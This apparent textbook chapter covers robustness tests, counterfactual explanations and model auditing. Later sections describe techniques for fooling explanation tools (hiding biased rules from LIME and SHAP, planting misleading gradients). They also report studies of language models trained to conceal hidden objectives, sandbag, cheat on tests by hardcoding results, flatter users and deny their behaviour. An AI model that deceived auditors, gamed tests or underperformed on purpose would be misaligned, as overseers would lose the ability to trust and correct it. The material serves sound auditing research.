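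"Great" and "not great" form one such set, and "bad" and "not bad" form another. The toy classifier labels "great", "bad" and "not bad" correctly, the last because the unit h adds 4 points and brings the score to 1. It mislabels "not great", so its accuracy is 75%, but it is consistent on only one of the two sets. A model that used only the words "great" and "bad" would have an accuracy of 50% and a consistency of zero.

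Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests. The editors worked without looking at any model's answers, because a set built around one model's mistakes would be unfairly hard for that model and too easy for others. They also note that a contrast set can show that a model has learned the wrong rule but can't prove that it has learned the right one, since nobody can test every possible edit.

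In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues organised such tests into a procedure called CheckList, modelled on software testing. Testers list the abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and write three types of test for each. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes these types, which the toy classifier can illustrate.

| Type of test | Example | Toy classifier |
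|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases | "great" should be positive | passes |
| Invariance: the label should stay the same | "a dull film" → "a dull Oscar film" | fails (oversensitive) |
| Directional expectation: the label should change in a given way | "great" → "not great" | fails (overstable) |

A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model used CheckList and found new faults, even though they had already tested the model extensively. In a separate study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many faults as people who did not.

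### Rewording the question in 2026

Current language models are far better than these older systems, but small changes in wording still affect them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, revised in October) altered the questions in existing benchmarks without changing the right answers. It introduced typos and spacing errors, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, added context such as a persona, or paraphrased the question. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, caused by the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

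| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline figure of about 21% comes from the smallest Llama model. Extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score most, while typos did the most damage to GPT-5's. The default typo setting is severe, with a 50% chance of altering each word. GPT-5 might also have done better with more reasoning, though on three of the most harmful changes, written reasoning reduced Claude's average drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures don't show how robust the best current models are.

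The drops also matter for comparing models. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's correctness comes from wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, let D be the question and P the way it is written. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

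The first term measures how much average correctness differs between questions, and is large when some are consistently harder than others. The second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the second term's share of the total.

Suppose the toy classifier labels two reviews, each in two wordings. It gets "a great film" right and "a terrific film" wrong, because "terrific" isn't in its vocabulary. It gets both "a bad film" and "an awful film" right. Its average correctness is 0.5 on the first review and 1 on the second, so the variance between reviews is 0.0625. The variance within each review is 0.25 for the first and 0 for the second, or 0.125 on average. The total variance is 0.1875, so wording accounts for two thirds of it.

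Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. A model that is nearly always right has little variance, so a few changed answers can make up a large share of it. A share of half therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's errors come from wording. The score also depends on which changes the testers choose. Because each model answered each version only once, ordinary randomness in its answers counts as brittleness too.

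These results hold only if the altered questions keep their right answers. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions with the four riskiest kinds of change, and it found only five that had lost something essential. One kind of failure came from splitting the phrase "greater than", which changed the logic of the question. Three experts checked a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. Since GPT-5 found almost no problems, most of the disagreements were presumably over questions the experts judged to be damaged. The true rate of damaged questions may therefore be a few per cent, which would explain part of the drop in accuracy but probably not most of it.

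### Failing without lacking the ability

A model can fail on an altered prompt even if it can do the task. When Romanou and colleagues split and misspelled words in programming problems, Qwen3 32B's success rate fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. But the models often copied the errors into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", for example, so the programs couldn't run even when their logic was sound. Putting quotation marks around a prompt with worked examples reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions from 33.1% to 10.7%. That is well below chance, so many of its outputs probably contained no answer the scoring program could read.

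Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, suggest another cause. Harmless changes to a prompt may shift a model's internal scores in one direction on average, as well as adding random noise. If so, subtracting a constant from the scores can sometimes restore the right answers. For example, suppose that putting a review in quotation marks lowered every score in the toy classifier by 2. "Great" would then score 0 and be labelled negative, although it would still score higher than "bad", now at −4. Adding 2 back would correct the label without retraining the classifier. But no single constant can undo a change that raises some scores and lowers others.

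### Patterns that really do predict the label

Some researchers dispute that adversarial failures are defects in learning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studied image classifiers and attributed adversarial examples to features that are highly predictive but brittle and incomprehensible to people. On this view, the attacker exploits something true that the classifier has learned about the data. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that this would also explain why an attack on one model often works on another, since both can learn the same features from similar data. The question remains open, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation in its title.

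The argument applies to the toy classifier. Suppose that 73% of the reviews that mention "Oscar", and contain none of the classifier's other words, are positive. The classifier gives these reviews a score of 1 and therefore a 0.73 probability of being positive, which is correct. Its weight for "Oscar" is right for reviews as people normally write them. The attack works because inserting the word raises the score without making the review more positive.

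Of the MNLI examples relevant to the word-overlap rule, 89% support it, so training rewards a model for learning the rule. The failures on HANS also show that the dataset differs from what its designers intended, and the remedy may be better data rather than a better learning method.

However, a pattern in the training data may not hold elsewhere. Award-winning films probably do get better reviews everywhere, so relying on "Oscar" will usually help. "Cat" indicates contradiction only because of how crowd workers wrote SNLI, so a model that relies on it will do worse on sentences from any other source. Both patterns predict the label on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data, so that test set can't show which pattern holds elsewhere. The argument also applies only to attacks that exploit such patterns, and it's hard to see what true pattern would justify changing an answer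 because the question has five quotation marks before and after it.

### Unusual inputs and ordinary use

One could also object that real film reviews don't begin with "zoning tapping fiennes". An attack searches for failures, so its success rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in normal use. Even the cases HANS tests are rare in MNLI, where only 261 of the 392,702 training examples contradict the word-overlap rule. If they are equally rare in the test set, a model could get all of them wrong and lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

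Rare cases can be the best way to discover which rule a model follows, because the right rule and the shortcut give the same answer on common ones. Belinkov and Glass say that whether a system should do well on specially chosen cases depends on its purpose, and they suggest comparing its results with people's. Spammers, for example, will look for unusual inputs that get past a filter. Such inputs needn't look strange to people. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) found triggers that work on many texts and seem natural to human readers.

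Other failures happen without an attacker, since people make typos and describe films with ordinary phrases like "not great". To estimate how often a model will fail on such inputs, a developer would have to multiply its error rate on each kind of input by how common that kind is among real users, and an attack doesn't measure either number.

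## Where explanation and attack meet

An attacker edits an input until the model's answer changes. The same edit can explain the original answer by showing what would have led to a different one. The smallest such edit is called a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The applicant learns what to change or contest without having to understand the model.

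### One search, two names

To find such a change, Wachter and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and look for the input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, y′ is the output they want, and d is a measure of distance. A program raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. If d measures the size of the change, this is the same search as the one for adversarial images, except that the adversarial search treats the desired output as a strict condition instead of a penalty. Wachter and colleagues call the adversarial version "a counterfactual by a different name".

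Two one-word edits change the toy classifier's label for "a dull film" from negative to positive.

| Edited review | z | Right answer | Counterfactual? | Adversarial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a great film | 2 | positive | yes | no |
| a dull Oscar film | 1 | negative | yes | yes |

Both edits reveal something true about the classifier. A developer could use the second to find a badly chosen weight, and a film's publicist could use it to make the classifier mislabel a bad review.

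Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two concepts differ because a model must be wrong on an adversarial example but can be right or wrong on a counterfactual. An image classifier that never made a mistake would therefore have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For a picture of a 3, one could still look for the most similar picture that it labels 9, but that label would be correct.

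Freiesleben also finds a smaller difference, which is that keeping the edit small matters more for an explanation than for an attack. An attack still works if the edit is slightly larger than necessary, but an unnecessary change can make an explanation misleading. If an edited loan application has a higher income and a different gender, and the higher income alone would have been enough for approval, the applicant will wrongly conclude that gender counted.

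Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent and attribute the difference to meaning, since people understand a change in income but not a slight change to thousands of pixels. Freiesleben replies that attackers can also use meaningful inputs, as when an applicant gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets. Both sides accept that the searches for the two overlap. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out when popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent and how far apart their solutions can be when they are not.

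### Counterfactuals for text

A counterfactual for text should also read like ordinary text, or the model may change its answer only because the input is strange. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use a second language model as an editor:

1. Mask the words with the largest gradients in the training texts, put each text's label in front, and train the editor to fill the gaps.
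2. Mask the most important words of the text to be explained, and put a different label in front.
3. Have the editor fill the gaps in several ways, and run each version through the classifier.
4. Adjust the share of masked words to find a small edit that produces the new label.

On IMDB reviews, the method changed the classifier's label every time and altered 17–19% of the words on average. Masking random words instead raised that share to 26–30%. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, the method succeeded 92–95% of the time but changed about a third of the words, too many for the edits to count as minimal.

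Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those people had made to 76 of the reviews when building contrast sets. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the people's edits were meant to change the correct answer, while MiCE's were meant to change the model's answer.

One edit changed "7/10" to "4/10" at the end of an enthusiastic review, which was enough to make the model's prediction negative and exposed its use of the rating as a shortcut. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that altered at most 5% of a review, and found that numerical ratings were among the words MiCE replaced most disproportionately. Whether the "4/10" edit is also an adversarial example depends on how the correct label is defined. A reader would probably still call the review positive, but IMDB's labels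 come from the reviewers' own ratings, and by that standard 4/10 is negative.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

Users can ask a large language model what would have changed its answer. If the toy classifier could answer this question about "great", it might say that it would have labelled "not great" negative, which sounds right but is false. Unlike most written rationales, this claim is easy to test, because anyone can run the classifier on the edited review.

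In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on descriptions of people and houses with two to four features each. For example, a model had to predict whether somebody of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible descriptions, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to all of them and find the smallest change that would alter each answer.

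When asked for a counterfactual without further instructions, the models suggested changes that altered the prediction on the income task 97% of the time on average. But the changes were often much larger than necessary. To explain why it had not predicted a house price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such an extreme example changes the prediction but reveals almost nothing about how small a change would have been enough.

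When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. Success on the income task fell to 36%, and across all the tasks the models found the smallest possible change only 15% of the time.

The reasoning models could calculate distances almost perfectly, so poor arithmetic can't explain their failures. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answers. Instead, it often wrote about the decision boundary of an external model. Telling it to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

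In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found that models' success at editing an input to get an intended answer depended heavily on the task. On school maths problems, most models' edits led to the intended answer less than 10% of the time. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B had to change a problem so that the answer became 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

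The evidence on model size is mixed. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to succeed more often, but on two of their datasets the larger Llama model succeeded 90% and 67% of the time, compared with 33% and 6% for the smaller one. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and natural language inference. With each doubling in size, a model's edit changed its own answer about 12 percentage points more often. The edits generally stayed close to the original, but nobody can search every possible film review for the smallest edit, so the larger models may still have changed more than they needed to.

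Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and matched human rationales better, but they were less faithful, because they changed the model's answer less often.

Training might make models' explanations of themselves more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs explanations, including counterfactual ones, that should be more faithful than a model's own, and trains the model on them. Pres and colleagues propose a more general objective that rewards a model when its descriptions of its behaviour match what it does. In one application, the model writes a prompt that it expects to make it break a given rule, and a program runs the prompt to check. If the model does break the rule, it has described its own behaviour correctly and also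 produced a successful attack.

### Removing words until nothing sensible is left

Counterfactual methods look for a small change that alters the answer. Input reduction instead looks for a large change that leaves it the same. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, use this procedure:

1. Score each word's importance to the model's prediction, using gradients.
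2. Remove the least important word.
3. Run the model on what remains.
4. If the prediction is the same, return to step 1. Otherwise, restore the last word and stop.

To find even shorter texts, they also let the search try removing other words with low scores.

The toy classifier labels "An Oscar film, not great" positive. The word "not" is removed first because it counts against that label. This raises the probability of a positive label from 0.88 to 0.95, so removing words can make a model more confident. "An", "film" and "Oscar" follow, leaving "great", which is a reasonable summary of why the classifier chose the label. But "a dull film" loses every word, because the classifier labels even an empty review negative, though with a probability of only 0.5.

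The models that Feng and colleagues tested were far more confident. One answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

On SQuAD, the reduced questions averaged 2.27 words, and the model's answers did not change. People's F1 score fell from 80.58 on the original questions to 31.72 on the reduced ones. When people compared the reduced questions with ones randomly shortened to the same length, they preferred the reduced version only 54% of the time.

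A model that has to pick an answer from a paragraph will pick something even if the question makes no sense, so it is not very surprising that it keeps the same answer. Its high confidence is more surprising. Feng and colleagues attribute this to training, which rewards models for being confident on proper questions but never for having low confidence on nonsensical ones.

Another question was where the Broncos had practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph described two teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed, which made the question impossible to answer, but the model remained about 90% confident. A saliency map would have correctly shown that the team's name had little influence on the model's prediction, which was a fault in the model.

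To fix this, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to stay accurate on ordinary inputs and to spread their probability as evenly as possible over the answers on reduced inputs.

| SQuAD | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score on full questions | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| Words left after reduction | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| People's F1 on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 |

The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened questions didn't have this effect. The repair was only partial, because people still did much worse on the reduced questions than on the originals.

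### Using attributions to plan an attack

If a saliency map correctly shows which words a model depends on, an attacker can use it to choose what to add to the input. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) tried this with integrated gradients on three question-answering models.

The first model answered questions about images. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", it correctly answered "very", but the map gave "symmetrical" little importance. Changing the word to "spherical" did not change the answer. The model kept more than half of its original accuracy when all words except "color" were deleted from every question. It kept 44% of its original accuracy even with empty questions, so much of its performance came from the image alone.

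Mudrakarta and colleagues then took common words with high attributions, made them into harmless phrases such as "in not many words", and added these to the questions. For comparison, they used phrases such as "tell me", made of words with low attributions. The table shows accuracy when a question counts as correct only if the model's answer stays correct with every phrase in the group.

| Task | No phrase (%) | High-attribution phrases (%) | Low-attribution phrases (%) |
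|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 61.1 | 19 | 46.9 |
| Questions about tables | 33.5 | 3.3 | 27.1 |

For tables, the comparison is slightly unfair because there were four high-attribution phrases and only two of the other kind. But each high-attribution phrase on its own lowered accuracy to between 10% and 24%, while accuracy with the others stayed at about 30% or more. This is good evidence that the attributions identified words that influence the model.

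The third model answered SQuAD questions, and the attack added distracting sentences like those of Jia and Liang. The attack failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective that the model gave high importance, and 40% of the time otherwise, so an attacker should keep those words. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) uses this to test whether attribution methods can predict which questions will resist such attacks. *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (2020) applied the same approach to another model that answers questions about images, and found that the word "many" could change an answer from "yellow" to "1".

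Gradients are useful for both explanation and attack, so one program can offer both. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) built *AllenNLP Interpret*, a toolkit with three kinds of saliency map and two attacks, HotFlip and input reduction. They count input reduction as an attack because it usually produces nonsense, but their examples show that it can also explain a prediction. It reduced one sentence to "in downtown", which was enough for a model to recognise the name of a place. They also used the toolkit to trace a sentiment model's wrong positive label to the phrase "tony hawk style".

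### Attacks on the explanation itself

An explanation can change much more than the prediction it explains. Feng and colleagues removed words from a question about who had won a free advertisement. At one step, removing the lowest-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important, although the answer stayed the same. Research in 2025 found a similar weakness in sparse autoencoders. Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input could substantially change which features were active while hardly affecting the model's output.

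A model's builder can exploit such weaknesses. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed how to hide a biased rule from LIME and SHAP. These methods run the model on altered copies of an input. The copies often look unlike real data, so the builder trains a detector to recognise them. The model then applies the biased rule to real inputs and a harmless rule to the copies, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

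A version of the toy classifier could do the same. Suppose it labels a normal sentence positive only if the sentence contains "Oscar", and a broken sentence positive only if the sentence contains "great". It labels "The film won an Oscar and it is great" positive because of "Oscar". But most of LIME's copies are broken sentences, such as "The won an Oscar it is", so LIME attributes the label to "great".

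In 2020, Wang and colleagues manipulated the gradients of text models by merging each model with a second network. This network had almost no effect on the predictions but very large gradients on words they chose, such as "the" and "of". Saliency maps, input reduction and gradient-guided attacks then all treated unimportant words as important.

We can do this to the toy classifier by adding the term 10 × (film² − film) to its score, where "film" is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise. The term is always zero, so no review's score changes. But when "film" is present, its gradient is 10, five times that of "great" in a review such as "a great film". Leave-one-out and integrated gradients still give "film" a score of 0, so comparing methods would expose this trick. A builder who knew which methods an auditor planned to use could try to deceive those as well.

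### When the builder is not trusted

These attacks matter less to developers debugging their own models, who have no reason to deceive themselves. But a bank that wants to hide discrimination could design its model to produce innocent-looking maps. Access to the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the misleading gradients produced by Wang and colleagues' method are the model's real gradients. The added term is easy to see in the toy classifier but would be much harder to find among billions of parameters.

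Counterfactuals are safer in one respect, because an auditor can check them using only the model's outputs. Changing "an Oscar" to "a prize" in the sentence above makes the label negative, which exposes the hidden rule. The edited sentence looks like an ordinary review, so the builder can't easily make the model treat it differently without also affecting real users' reviews. The auditor needs to test the same model that the public uses.

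Auditors should choose for themselves which parts of the input to change. In one of Wachter and colleagues' experiments, a model predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam score and their race. For five students, the researchers calculated the smallest change to the inputs that would bring the predicted grade to the average. For both Black students, that change included changing their race to white. For the three white students, it involved only the exam score, even though the same model made the predictions. A bank could likewise truthfully give an applicant a counterfactual that mentions only income, even if race also affected the decision. To find out whether it did, an auditor would have to change the applicant's race, keep everything else the same, and run the model again.

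## Whether the methods help people predict a model and find its faults

The bank's auditor had an obvious suspicion and could test it by changing one input. Often nobody knows what to suspect, and people hope to find out from an explanation. Researchers have used two kinds of test to check whether explanations help. In a prediction test, people read explanations of some of a model's answers and then guess its other answers. In a planted-fault test, a researcher trains a fault into a model and sees whether people can find it.

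### Guessing what the model will do

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports two kinds of prediction test. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations, then guess the model's answers on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then guess the model's answer to an edited version of that input.

An accurate explanation can still lead to a wrong guess. For the toy classifier, the leave-one-out scores in "not bad" are 3 for "not" and 2 for "bad". Someone who mistook these scores for the words' own weights would wrongly guess that the classifier labels "bad" alone as positive.

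About 30 undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics were tested on two networks, one that judged the sentiment of film reviews and one that predicted from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000. They guessed the models' answers first without explanations and then again, on the same inputs, with them. In the forward test, half of the model's answers were wrong, so people couldn't do well by judging the reviews themselves. The table shows how explanations changed their accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures and the last two group the same guesses in different ways.

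| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy, %) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME: weights for a few words or features | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor: a rule that makes the answer very likely | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype: a similar example | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary: edits that change the answer | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
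| Composite: all four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant (LIME on income and Prototype on edited inputs), and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error are 8 to 13 points, so the study could have missed a useful gain. Seeing the same examples a second time might also help people a little, even without explanations.

In one case, the explanations didn't show that an edit would change the model's answer. The model rated a review positive when it called a film "bittersweet", but negative after an edit replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others. The Anchor rule was that "bittersweet" makes a positive answer very likely, which doesn't reveal what happens without the word. LIME gave all three edited words tiny weights, which suggested that the edit wouldn't matter. Only 7 of 13 guesses about the model's answer were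 right.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. For film reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, although it hardly improved participants' predictions of the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated highly, so users' ratings are a poor substitute for testing whether explanations improve predictions.

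Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the explained examples. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) gave 30 crowdworkers a larger set of 40 explained film reviews and again found no definite benefit when they guessed the model's answers on 20 other reviews.

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues let people experiment with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, and BERT about 90%. Participants guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without changing the experience the review described. They saw the effect of their edits immediately. After every two reviews with explanations, they did the same with one that had no explanation.

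Even then, no explanation clearly improved their guesses. Highlights from LIME and integrated gradients also didn't help them lower BERT's confidence on the unexplained reviews, but word weights and cue words from a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did. These weights and cue words describe BERT more crudely than a map of its own gradients does, but they apply to every review rather than just one.

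People also relied on explanations without learning much from them. Those who could see a linear classifier's weights changed its answer on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for those who couldn't. When reviews were shown without the weights, people who had seen them earlier changed the answer on 16.0% and the others on 15.0%, though the first group lowered the model's confidence more.

Tests with people are slow, but a language model can guess the explained model's answers in their place. However, according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), such a simulator can bypass the explanation, presumably by working out the answer itself.

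### Finding a planted fault

In an early planted-fault test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. The classifier learned to label any animal in front of snow a wolf. More than a third of the graduate students who looked at its predictions trusted it, and their trust dropped substantially after they saw explanations. But nearly half of the students had mentioned the snow before seeing any explanation, so this fault was fairly easy to guess.

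*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) compared people who knew about possible shortcuts with people who didn't. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, assessed classifiers of dog breeds. Some classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, such as a tag in the picture. Participants rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

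| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of chosen concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the faulty model unless they had been warned. Among those who had been warned, only people using TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept defined beforehand, so it can expose reliance on a tag only if somebody thinks to test for tags.

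The ratings are slightly more encouraging than that conclusion. People who weren't warned rated the shortcut model a point lower than the sound one when they had saliency maps, and rated both the same when they had no explanation. But the lower rating was still a 3, which is neutral and wouldn't stop anyone from using the model.

A saliency map can highlight a shortcut only if the input contains it. Someone who studied the toy classifier's maps for "great", "bad" and "not bad" would not discover the "Oscar" shortcut. Maps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency methods often highlighted the tag even for models that didn't use it.

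These experiments used pictures, but *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes a small test with text. The researchers altered IMDB reviews so that certain adjectives, first names or pronouns indicated the label. Nine graduate students each did three tasks, each with a different kind of explanation and planted word. In each task, they saw ten reviews the model had misclassified, tried their own inputs, and named the words they suspected.

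| Explanation | Planted words found (%) | Inputs tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential training reviews | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.6 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with important words highlighted | 47.0 | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students gave up early when they had to work out for themselves why a training review was influential. The combined method was best even allowing for the extra two minutes. But no group worked without explanations, so the test doesn't show how much the students would have found just by trying inputs. They also knew they were looking for words linked to a label, which is a substantial hint.

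### Auditing models that hide a behaviour

The same kind of test works for large language models, which can also learn to deny the fault. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal this objective. Three of four auditing teams found the objective, but four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of its users, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. In another exercise that year, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

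In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess to their behaviour, using a stronger method for half of each group.

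In each run, the auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 25,000 tokens while investigating a model, then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess correct. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools.

| Tools | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus plain text for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Chat, plus user messages written by the model | 53.2 |
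| Chat, plus chosen openings for the model's replies | 51.6 |
| Chat, plus transcripts from another auditing program | 30.9 |
| Chat, plus activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3 |

Chatting with a model was enough on its own to find behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery. It revealed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64.

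The three best tools need no access to the model's activations, but each relied on a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than chat. Five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these five did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat on average.

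The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. Having the model continue plain text succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, probably because this resembles their training. No tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training.

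These results also depend on the agent. Sparse-autoencoder features for one model pointed to the format of programming problems, a relevant clue because the model cheated on impossible problems by hardcoding the expected results. The agent asked generic programming questions and missed the cheating. A more capable auditor might get more from the same features. Because wrong guesses were not penalised, the success rates don't measure how often the tools caused false alarms.

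*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a newer white-box tool, which trains one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. On a benchmark built around an intentionally misaligned model, agents with these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This test is narrower than the one on 56 models, but it suggests that the weak results for white-box tools may not last.

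### Single units as an auditor's tool

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's existing units could serve as tools, without training a sparse autoencoder or collecting labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose units based on the passages that activated them most, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they made more likely. The chosen units were usually worse at spotting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than searches for keywords or similar passages. They are therefore most useful when nobody has labelled examples yet.

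Units also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had added. Shone and Dunlap compared each unit in the fine-tuned model with the same unit in the original. They did this for models with backdoors, which misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, and built methods that find the added behaviour from the weights. In the toy classifier, this would mean noticing that the weight of "Oscar" had risen from 0 to 1. The auditor wouldn't need to think of a review that mentions an Oscar, but would need the weights from before and after the change.

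### Faults that nobody thinks to test for

One argument for testing a model's behaviour is that it finds more faults per hour than looking inside the model. The results of Sheshadri and colleagues suggest this, but their study limited only the auditor's own writing, not the helper model's work or the tools' outputs. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) notes that earlier evaluations mostly ignored how quickly users find a fault. Many showed people only inputs that contained the fault, which left out the searching that takes up much of a real tester's time.

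The usual reply is that tests find only the faults whose triggers somebody thinks to try. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary input out of 10,000, a thousand random tests have less than a 10% chance of including it. Madsen and colleagues similarly point out that measures of bias cover only the attributes somebody has chosen to measure. They mention a hospital whose hiring system accepted only people with programming experience for jobs entering patient data, a bias few people would have thought to check for.

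The reply is weaker when a program proposes the triggers. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write user messages, it wrote as users who worked at Anthropic. By following this up, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

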